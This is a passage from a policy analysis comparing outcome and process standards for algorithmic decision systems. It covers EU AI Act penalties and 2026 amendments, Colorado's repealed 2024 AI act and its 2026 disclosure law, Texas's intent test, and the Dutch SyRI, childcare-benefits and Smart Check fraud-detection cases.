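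Article 82 is the closest the Act comes to an outcome standard, but it applies only going forward, with no fine for what a compliant system has already done and no compensation for the people it rejected. A job applicant can complain to the authority and can ask the employer to explain the program's role in a decision that seriously affects her. To seek compensation, she has to use other law, such as discrimination or data protection law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not the loss of a chance at a job. For the harms it does cover, Jacobs and colleagues warn providers that a CE mark does not protect them against claims.

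A provider or deployer that breaks its main duties risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to slightly larger companies.

### What changed in July 2026

The amendments give different kinds of system different starting dates.

| System | When the high-risk duties start |
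|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If the provider lawfully sells one copy of the CV program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment, and its private customers will have no duties under Article 26. This gives the provider a reason to release the program early and then avoid significant design changes, including changes that would make it fairer.

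Deployers' duties have also changed. The Act used to require them to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, which came close to a duty to achieve a result. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but under the new wording they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

Deployers may now also process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. An employer could use health records to test whether the CV program rejects people who have been ill. It must protect the records, keep them from other parties and delete them afterwards, so it could tell the provider what it found but not share the records. Missing demographic data undermined both South Wales Police's review of its cameras and New York's audits. The new right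 removes one legal obstacle to collecting such data but does not require deployers to collect it.

A deployer writing a fundamental rights impact assessment can now refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it, which saves work but makes it easier to treat the fundamental rights assessment as a formality. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain an AI system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary.

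Supervision has also become more centralised. When one company makes both the hiring system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the company, while national authorities still supervise the employers that use the system.

### Self-assessment and its critics

In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, Wachter (2024) argues that the Act relies too heavily on self-regulation and self-certification, with weak oversight and wide exceptions. She blames lobbying by large technology companies and member states, and recommends third-party assessments and external audits. Her description is accurate for hiring tools, because no outside party has to review the provider's documentation before the tool is used on applicants.

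The 2026 amendments strengthened outside checks only for AI in regulated products, leaving hiring tools under internal control. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that the Commission's first draft would have allowed some assessments of regulated products to cover the company's procedures without testing the AI. The final text requires assessors to examine both the procedures and the AI, and adds continuing surveillance of the quality management system.

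Critics also say the high-risk category is both too wide and too narrow. The EU's legislators partly accepted the first complaint by narrowing the definition of a safety component, which they thought would otherwise cover AI that only improves convenience or efficiency. Wachter wants more high-risk categories and wider bans. Jacobs and colleagues found a gap in medicine, where most custom-made devices need no outside certification whatever their risk, so the Act's product-safety route does not classify the AI inside them as high-risk. Any law that sorts systems by a list of uses will be too wide in some places and too narrow in others, and these mistakes are harder to correct when the list depends on older laws written without AI in mind.

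Reed and colleagues object more fundamentally that regulation of this kind assumes people can foresee and control what a system will do. That assumption is plausible for a program that scores CVs, but less so for an AI agent that is told to fill a vacancy and decides for itself how to search for candidates, which other software to use and whom to contact. The agent's behaviour can shift with use, and a risk may arise only when components from different suppliers interact. The provider's file describes the agent as tested, but the agent may behave differently six months later. The Act's main response is monitoring after sale, but Reed and colleagues doubt that supervision after the event can control risks that build up this way.

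The charge that the Act produces box-ticking is harder to assess before anyone has completed the required paperwork. Documents are useful mainly because outsiders can test them. The UK regulator could find the gaps in Snap's data protection impact assessment only because the company had to write it and hand it over. Under the AI Act, a provider like the manufacturer of South Wales Police's software must also document its training data, and an authority can demand the documentation.

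The public EU database will also include the instructions for most high-risk systems, with their accuracy figures. If the provider states that the CV program wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants, an authority can run it on 400 CVs that experts have graded as qualified. If the stated rate is correct, the program should reject about 20, and 40 rejections would be very unlikely.

Standards would let authorities repeat that test across hundreds of products. If every provider measures wrongful rejections in the same way, one inspector can compare their figures and pick out the suspicious ones, and small providers do not have to invent their own methods. This is the best argument for building the system on standards, but it holds only if the standards prescribe comparable measurements and the authorities have the staff to use them. The EU's legislators cited delays in setting up both the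 standards and the authorities as reasons for the postponement.

The Commission can make hiring tools subject to assessment by notified bodies without a new act of Parliament and Council. It has to consider how well internal control has reduced the risks and whether enough notified bodies are available. Most of the evidence on internal control will have to come from incident reports and inspections, which cannot begin for hiring tools before December 2027.

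## Colorado's repealed duty of care and the disclosure law that replaced it

Colorado was the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), but it replaced the statute before enforcing it against any company. Like the EU's AI Act, the 2024 act focused on high-risk systems, requiring deployers to manage the systems' risks and providers (which Colorado calls "developers") to hand over documentation. It also imposed a general duty of reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, which the AI Act does not. The replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027, drops that duty and the assessments the 2024 act required. It instead requires companies to tell people when software influences an important decision and to give them a way to question decisions that go against them.

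### The duty of care

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination by its result, as any condition in which using an AI system leads to unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their age, disability, race, sex or another protected characteristic. The duty of care, however, concerned conduct. Providers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination, so a discriminatory result was not in itself a breach. Because the duty did not depend on injury, the attorney general could apparently have acted against a careless firm before its system harmed anyone.

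The duty covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, significant decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The CV program would have been covered, and its penalty for employment gaps could have been algorithmic discrimination because a long illness can cause such a gap and can amount to a disability.

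An employer using the program would have had to:

- run a risk management programme that was reasonable for its size and in light of recognised frameworks, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- complete an impact assessment, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification;
- review the program every year to ensure that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination;
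- notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that it had;
- tell applicants about the program beforehand, and give those it rejected the main reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal.

The impact assessment had to analyse foreseeable risks of discrimination and list "any metrics" the employer used, but the act did not prescribe a metric or a limit. Unlike Canada's, the assessment was private. The attorney general could demand a copy, but the state's open records law did not apply to it.

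### The presumption and the defence

If the attorney general sued, the law presumed that a deployer had used reasonable care if it had complied with the section of the act listing its duties and with any rules made under it. The attorney general could rebut this presumption with evidence.

Suppose the CV program has run for ten months, advancing 5% of applicants with long gaps due to illness and 20% of everyone else, and the attorney general learns of the pattern from a complaint. The employer submits its risk programme, its impact assessment and its notices to applicants. The court then presumes that the employer was careful unless the attorney general proves otherwise, perhaps by showing that the provider's documentation warned about employment gaps and the employer ignored it. The employer wins if the assessment was thorough and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem, even though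 its program discriminated.

The drafting left some doubt about how much the presumption protected deployers. To qualify, a deployer had to comply with a section that included the duty of care itself, so the rule was circular if read literally. The section also required a yearly review "to ensure" that the system was not discriminating. If that wording required a result, a deployer whose system discriminated had not complied and lost the presumption in the very cases where it needed it. The more natural reading is that the deployer only had to carry out the review, but no court ever ruled on the question.

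The act also gave a defence to a firm that could prove it had discovered and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. An employer could have used this defence if its yearly review uncovered the 5% rate and it then removed the penalty for gaps, but not if it first heard of the problem from the attorney general. The act did not define "cure", so it is unclear whether the employer also had to reconsider the people it had wrongly rejected during those ten months.

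These provisions gave firms conflicting incentives. A firm that discovered discrimination would have had to report it, which was a reason not to look. But a firm that skipped its yearly review would have forfeited the presumption and had little chance of the defence. The act probably gave firms more reason to look than not to, at least if they expected the attorney general to take an interest in them.

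Neither protection applied to a claim by the applicant. The act gave her no new right to sue, but she could still sue under existing discrimination law, where the employer's paperwork created no presumption in its favour. Some state laws protect businesses more. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, for example, gives a company a defence against private lawsuits over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. A similar rule for AI could have allowed the employer to use its file to defeat the applicant's claim as well as the state's.

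### How the act fell

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 but urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, the National Law Review reported. They had not agreed on improvements by August 2025, when a special session delayed the effective date to 30 June 2026, according to an update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024). That autumn Polis convened a working group on AI policy to find a replacement.

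President Trump singled out Colorado's law in a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, saying its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing the act, which it called unconstitutional, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The US Department of Justice intervened on xAI's side, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement.

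Lawmakers introduced the replacement four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* traces the new bill's content to the working group, which had started months before xAI sued. Ropes & Gray (2026) attribute the change to scrutiny from both the federal government and the governor. Given the timing, the lawsuit may have determined when the act was repealed, but the governor had wanted to change it since the day he signed it.

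Federal criticism of the act continued after its repeal. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a July 2026 Trump administration proposal aimed at state AI laws named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

### What the 2026 act requires

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a decision in much the same fields. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The CV program therefore still qualifies, and would even if a recruiter read every application, as long as the scores affected the recruiter's choices.

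The two acts compare as follows for an employer that buys the program:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination | None |
| Risk management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | At the start, every year and after major changes | Not required |
| Review for discrimination | Every year | Not required |
| Discrimination the employer discovers | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No report |
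| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person, where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After a rejection | Main reasons and the system's contribution | Description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correcting data | Any incorrect personal data | Inaccurate personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
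| Records | Assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |
| Fewer than 50 employees | Exempt from the programme and assessments, on conditions | No exemption |
| Chance to fix a violation | Defence for firms that find and cure it themselves | 60 days after the attorney general's notice, until 2030 |
| Who enforces the act | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
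| Existing discrimination law | Still applies | Still applies, with new rules on sharing fault |

In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a supporter of the bill argued that people refused a home or a job "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". The statute requires less. The employer must describe the decision and the program's role in it and, on request, name the program and the types and sources of personal data it used. It drops the 2024 act's explicit duty to disclose the main reasons for the decision. The applicant who had been ill might learn that a program scored her work history and that the employer rejected her because of the score, without learning that her employment gap was the cause.

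The right to correct data would not help her either, because the gap in her CV is accurate and the act does not require the employer to correct a score. Her best hope is human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the program's output. Such a reviewer might well put her through, although by then the job could have gone to someone else.

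A rejected applicant has a right to a review only where one is commercially reasonable. Suppose an employer rejects 8,000 of its 10,000 applicants in a year and 5% of those rejected ask for a review. At 15 minutes each, the 400 reviews take 100 hours, which a large employer could hardly call unreasonable. If half of them ask, the reviews take 1,000 hours, and the employer has a stronger argument for refusing. The right is therefore weakest where a program rejects the most people and they are most suspicious of it.

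Enforcement looks limited. A violation can cost up to $20,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but if the attorney general thinks a firm can cure the violation, the firm usually gets 60 days to do so before facing enforcement. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. For the first year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190, on the assumption that it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Colorado may run into the same problem as New York, where a small staff waited for complaints, but its rejected applicants should at least receive a letter telling them that software was involved, which gives them a better basis for complaining than New York's job seekers have.

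From January 2028, the attorney general must also report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many cure periods it has offered. This requirement expires with the cure period on 1 January 2030, so the public may get only two reports.

### Who pays when the program discriminates

Colorado's outcome standard is its existing discrimination law, which includes claims based on a practice's unequal effects. The 2026 act does not make compliance a defence to such a claim, and using software does not excuse a discriminatory decision. An employer that sent every notice on time and offered every review could still lose a discrimination case.

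The act also requires courts to divide liability between the provider and the employer according to their relative fault. If a court finds the provider 70% at fault for a $100,000 loss, the provider's share is $70,000. The provider is liable only if the employer used the program in a way that the provider intended, documented, marketed or agreed to.

The act voids any contract clause that makes the employer cover the provider's liability for the provider's own part in the discrimination, or the reverse. A provider that sells its program to hundreds of employers therefore cannot pass its liability on to them, which gives it a reason to fix the program. Companies may still insure against their own liability. The act creates no new right to collect one company's share from the other, so if the provider in the example goes bankrupt or otherwise cannot pay, the applicant may recover only 30,000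 unless existing law lets her claim the rest from the employer.

### The unfinished rules and the pending suit

The 2026 act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office published a first draft on 11 August 2026 and took comments until at least 26 October, the date of the public hearing. The draft covered details that affect how much the rights protect applicants, including what a rejected applicant must be told, who is qualified to carry out a human review and what records the employer must keep. The office also asked the public to choose between two tests for when a hiring tool is covered, as Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains.

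A revised draft followed on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that final rules would arrive only shortly before firms had to follow them. The attorney general had promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that this promise does not bind future decisions and asked for a grace period of at least 12 months or staged deadlines. The timing complaint is fair, though the main duties have been in the statute since May. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and two consumer organisations wanted stronger rules.

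xAI's suit was still pending in early October, with enforcement of the 2024 act suspended, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The suspension mattered because of a detail in the new act's timing. Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote in May that the 2024 act would not take effect, but the repeal itself starts only on 1 January 2027. Read literally, the old duties stayed on the statute book from 30 June with nobody enforcing them. Much of what xAI attacked disappears in January. Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless warned in May that the case could delay the new act, while Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the start date on 20 November.

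### Assessing every use or waiting for complaints

The policy analyst Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, argued against laws like the 2024 act in newsletter essays such as *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America* (2025). He objects to the cost of assessing every use beforehand. A general chatbot can help with almost any decision, so the duty to assess extends to ordinary work in every firm that uses one for something important. Firms pay for the paperwork whether or not anyone has reason to suspect harm, and some decide a useful tool is not worth the trouble. The discrimination the paperwork is meant to prevent is already illegal.

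The strength of this argument depends on how often assessments find discrimination. Suppose an assessment costs $5,000 a year, one use in 20 discriminates, and an assessment catches half of those cases. Then one assessment in 40 prevents harm, and the duty is worth its cost only if the average harm prevented exceeds $200,000. The CV program screens thousands of people, so the harm prevented could easily exceed that, but the harm prevented when a manager uses a chatbot to compare four candidates for a promotion would not. The 2024 act reduced the problem by letting one assessment cover a set of comparable systems and by sparing many small firms the assessment, but its main test was the kind of decision, regardless of how many people a system affected.

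The case against the repeal is that the new law depends on somebody first noticing the harm. Suppose a hiring program advances applicants with long gaps in their CVs a quarter as often as everyone else. Under the 2026 act, each rejected applicant can receive an accurate letter about her own rejection that doesn't mention this disparity. Only the employer or the provider has the data to calculate it, and neither has to. The 2024 act required the employer to look for such disparities every year and report what it found. Consumer advocates have good reason to regard the end of that requirement as the greatest loss in the repeal, because a right to sue for discrimination is of little use to someone who has no way of suspecting it.

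A law could answer both arguments by requiring a yearly comparison of results, without the other paperwork, for systems that decide about more than a set number of people. Ball's objection is weak against such a rule, because a firm that already keeps records of thousands of decisions can count them cheaply, although it would often lack data on who had been ill. Neither Colorado act took this form. The 2024 act never took effect, so there is no evidence of how many discriminatory systems its reviews would have caught.

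### Texas and the intent test

Texas considered a bill much like Colorado's 2024 act, with a duty of care and impact assessments, but chose another approach. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Under the act, unequal effects alone are not enough to prove that intent.

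The CV program would almost certainly be lawful under the Texas act, because its provider wanted a quick way to sort applications and nobody meant to exclude people who had been ill. The intent test is easy to comply with, since an employer need not write anything, but it does not cover unintended harm, whether the firm was careless or careful. It may also discourage testing, because an employer that measures a large disparity and keeps using the program has created evidence that it knew. The act partly offsets this with a defence for firms that find a violation through their own testing. A firm that finds one through an internal review has the defence only if it also substantially follows NIST's framework or another recognised one. As in Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the act, after 60 days' notice, and federal discrimination law continues to apply to employers in the state.

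Congress is considering both pre-release controls and liability for the most advanced AI models. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

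## Three Dutch welfare systems: SyRI, childcare benefits and Smart Check

Colorado repealed its 2024 act before anyone had applied it to a system. The Netherlands has more of a record, because three Dutch fraud-detection systems were judged after public bodies had used them on benefit claimants. In February 2020 a court struck down the law that authorized SyRI, without deciding whether the system had wronged anyone. In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the Ministry of Finance over childcare benefits, after the tax administration had spent years wrongly accusing parents of fraud. In November 2023 Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, its own welfare model, after testing it on real applications for a few months.

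### SyRI and the right to private life

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (risk indication system), let Dutch public bodies combine their records to find people worth investigating for fraud involving benefits, taxes or employment rules. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked. Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project. They could supply 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debt, education and health insurance records. An agency replaced names and addresses with codes, linked the records and ran a risk model on them.

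The model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones. Anyone whose total reached a fixed cut-off became a potential hit. The agency then decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who chose which people the minister would issue a "risk report" on. A report could stay on a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

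The government gave a few examples of what might count as a risk, such as a person with several lock-up garages who registers several vehicles in a short time. It kept the real indicators secret, saying that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour to them. The minister announced each project in the official gazette but had no duty to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them. The five projects begun since 2015 all covered neighbourhoods that officials regarded as problem areas.

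Civil rights organisations sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Two writers also sued as individuals, but the court declared their claims inadmissible. The case was therefore about the legislation, and the claimants did not have to present anyone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged.

The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which Edward Bridges also relied on in Cardiff. Under Article 8, a state may interfere with private life only if the interference serves a legitimate aim, is proportionate to it, and could not reasonably be less intrusive. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify an instrument like SyRI. They also rejected the claimants' objection that SyRI projects had achieved nothing, because the state did not have to show in advance that the system was effective.

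The government lost on safeguards, for several connected reasons:

- Nobody outside could check the model. The government called it a simple decision tree and the claimants called it data mining, and the judges could not verify the government's account because it had not disclosed the model.
- SyRI might have linked risk to low income or an immigrant background, and the court had no means of telling whether anything prevented this. The analysts' check of each hit did not help, since their method was secret too.
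- Each body decided whether its own records were necessary, but no independent party assessed the combined set before a project began. The committee that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.
- The government had carried out a DPIA for the legislation before the GDPR applied and none for the individual projects. The court did not accept this without an explanation, especially as there had been only five projects.

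The judges held that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect because they breached Article 8. They did not rule out risk profiling as such, so the legislature could try again with better safeguards. They also declined to order the government to disclose the risk models it had used or to destroy the data.

The court weighed the public benefit against the intrusion, so its standard was not purely one of process, but everything it found missing was procedural, namely disclosure, independent review and a proper assessment. If it had required proof of a wrongful flag, the claim would have failed unfairly, because SyRI's secrecy kept that evidence out of reach. People did not know that SyRI had flagged them, and they could not have shown an error in a model they were not allowed to see. The drawback of judging SyRI this way is that its record remains unknown, since the ruling does not establish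 whether it mostly caught fraudsters or mostly troubled poor neighbourhoods.

### How the tax administration used nationality

Most parents in the Netherlands cannot afford childcare without the state's childcare benefit. A department of the tax administration awards and pays the benefit and recovers overpayments. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), the data protection authority's decision to fine the responsible minister, describes how the department looked for incorrect claims.

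From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model with a self-learning algorithm and dozens of indicators. The model scored all applications each month, and an employee checked the 100 with the highest scores by hand. From March 2016 or earlier until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Combined with other indicators, a foreign nationality could raise the score enough to trigger a check.

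Nationality is somewhat relevant to the benefit because foreign applicants must be living in the country lawfully. But EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality and non-EU citizens with a valid permit are entitled to it. An indicator of lawful residence would have served the purpose better and been less intrusive. The regulator concluded that the department did not need the nationality indicator and that using it was discriminatory.

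Staff also searched by nationality themselves. From 2013 they regularly counted applicants by nationality, and when they suspected organised fraud they looked up the nationality of the people involved. They ran 213 such queries between May 2018 and February 2019 alone. In 2014, after fraud signals, they requested extra information on all 6,074 applicants with Ghanaian nationality and all 363 with Bulgarian nationality. The regulator found no evidence in the searches that nationality helped to detect organised fraud.

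The tax administration also kept a blacklist, the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (fraud signalling facility). Between November 2013 and February 2020, staff used it to record suspected and proven fraud by at least 244,273 people and 30,000 business owners. Staff consulted it when they assessed tax returns and benefit claims, built risk models and decided whether to fine people with debts, so an unproven suspicion could affect several decisions about the same person.

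### From a check to a debt

A high risk score led only to an extra check. The worst harm came afterwards, when the tax administration applied the benefit rules on an all-or-nothing basis. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and a parent who could not document her full share could lose the entire benefit for the year. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.

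Suppose a family received 12,000 euros and had to contribute 1,500 of its own money, but could prove it had paid only 1,400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family had to repay all 12,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reclaimed a small part. Officials also refused the usual payment plan to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens records that some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros and that many applicants were in serious financial trouble for years.

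Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Trouw and Lighthouse Reports. The article attributes the scandal to the algorithm, but the algorithm can account for at most about a fifth of the accusations. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected 7,200 in six years. The rest must have come from other investigations, many of which staff began themselves. An audit of the model might have found the nationality indicator, but it would have missed the manual searches and the repayment rule.

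### The reckoning

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed Parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021.

Reed and colleagues write that the tax authority defended itself by saying that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. The fine decision records no such defence. It records that the minister accepted the findings in September 2020 and said that nationality should never have been used. The authority may have made the argument at another stage, but it would still be a weak one.

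One reason is the legal test. The regulator asked whether comparable applicants were treated differently, to their disadvantage, without an objective justification, and no part of that test depends on intent. The GDPR also makes an organisation responsible for the processing it chooses to carry out, which includes adopting a model. The facts also weaken the argument. By the minister's own account, the department put nationality into the model because of what inspectors had found in the past, and employees wrote the searches for Ghanaian and Bulgarian applicants. Under an intent test like the one in Texas, the argument might have saved the model but is unlikely to have saved the searches.

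The fine had three parts: 750,000 euros for unnecessarily storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, and 1 million each for the risk model and the fraud searches. The regulator raised the last two above the normal band because they were discriminatory. In April 2022 it issued another fine, of 3.7 million euros, for the blacklist. Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a law firm's timeline of Dutch privacy fines, lists the lack of a legal ground, incorrect data and poor security among the reasons. It also lists a fine of 50,000 euros against the city of Rotterdam and the police for using camera cars without a DPIA, so the regulator has punished a missing document too, though with a much smaller fine.

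The two fines on the tax administration total 6.45 million euros, or about 184 euros for each accused parent. The Ministry of Finance paid them, so public money moved from one part of the state to another and none went to the parents.

The regulator was also slow, partly because it depended on the organisation it was investigating for information. It received a tip about dual nationality in April 2017. That July, the head of the tax administration told the regulator that the benefits department held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Both statements were wrong or incomplete, and the department did not correct them until April 2019. The regulator published its findings in July 2020 and intended to announce a sanction that autumn, but it was short of staff, according to the technology news site Computable. It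 imposed the fine in November 2021, four and a half years after the tip.

In December 2020 the government promised at least 30,000 euros in compensation to each wronged parent, with more for those who could show larger losses. The expected cost grew from about half a billion euros to several billion. Many parents waited years for officials to assess their full losses, partly because officials had to reconstruct old files to work out what each family had lost.

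Since then, supervision has again focused on process. In August 2025 the regulator asked the tax administration for a plan to test its selection tools against the GDPR's limits on automated decisions (Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie*, 2025). In March 2026 the regulator was still reassessing the administration's privacy organisation (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, 2026).

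### Smart Check on paper

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the childcare scandal became widely known. The city's caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to do the first screening, so that it would investigate fewer people and be right more often. It projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year.

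The model considered 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose scores people can explain, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

Amsterdam did almost everything that guidance on responsible AI recommends. The city carried out a DPIA and a human rights assessment similar to the one the EU AI Act will require of public bodies, and it listed the system in the government's public Algorithm Register under *Researchworthiness*. Its data protection officer, an independent privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The only refusal came from the Participation Council, a 15-member body that represents welfare recipients. Its objections led the city to drop some variables,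 including age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

Officials also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the newsroom's account of its methods, gives figures for the city's original model that show how much depended on the choice:

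| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly.

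The measures pull against each other. Let $f$ be the share of a group that the model flags and $e$ the share of those flags that are wrong. The share of the group wrongly flagged is then

$$w = f \times e$$

For Dutch applicants, $w$ is 34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%. If the city kept both flagging rates and lowered $w$ for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, their $e$ would have to fall to 25.8%, against 39.6% for Dutch applicants. A flag would then mean something quite different for the two groups. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no useful model that makes mistakes can equalise all of these measures at once.

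The city tested its model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

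To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the past cases in the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more weight to those who had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap between nationalities nearly disappeared. The gap between parents and people without children grew, but the city had not looked at parenthood.

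### Smart Check in use

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot to April to July, and Lighthouse Reports to June to August. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, but according to the account published by the Pulitzer Center, a person also reviewed the same applications. If there was no parallel screening, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results. In either case, an enforcement officer checked each flag, another investigated, and a third employee decided on the benefit.

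The model did worse than in the tests. It was meant to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The excess flags have a simple explanation. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the model overestimated how many applicants needed investigation. Raising the score needed for a flag would have reduced the excess. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, or about 22% more women than men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.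 If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many women and twice as many men, chance would do so only about one time in 30. A short trial limits the number of people harmed, but it also provides less evidence.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. No court or regulator had ordered the city to stop. The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but conceded that the city could not say definitely that the model was not discriminating. The project had cost roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. Smart Check came close to a self-imposed performance standard, because the city chose its measure of fairness beforehand and acted on the result, but the city had not published a limit on how large a gap it would tolerate.

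Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, does not consider this a success for responsible AI. Before the pilot, he objected that correcting for nationality would not protect, say, migrant women, and that the city should not use past behaviour to judge what its citizens would do. He was partly right on the first point, since new disparities appeared where the city had not corrected for them. The project was stopped because of the measurements, after the assessments and approvals had let it proceed.

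After stopping Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry does not mention that the pilot found otherwise.

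### Why the judgments came when they did

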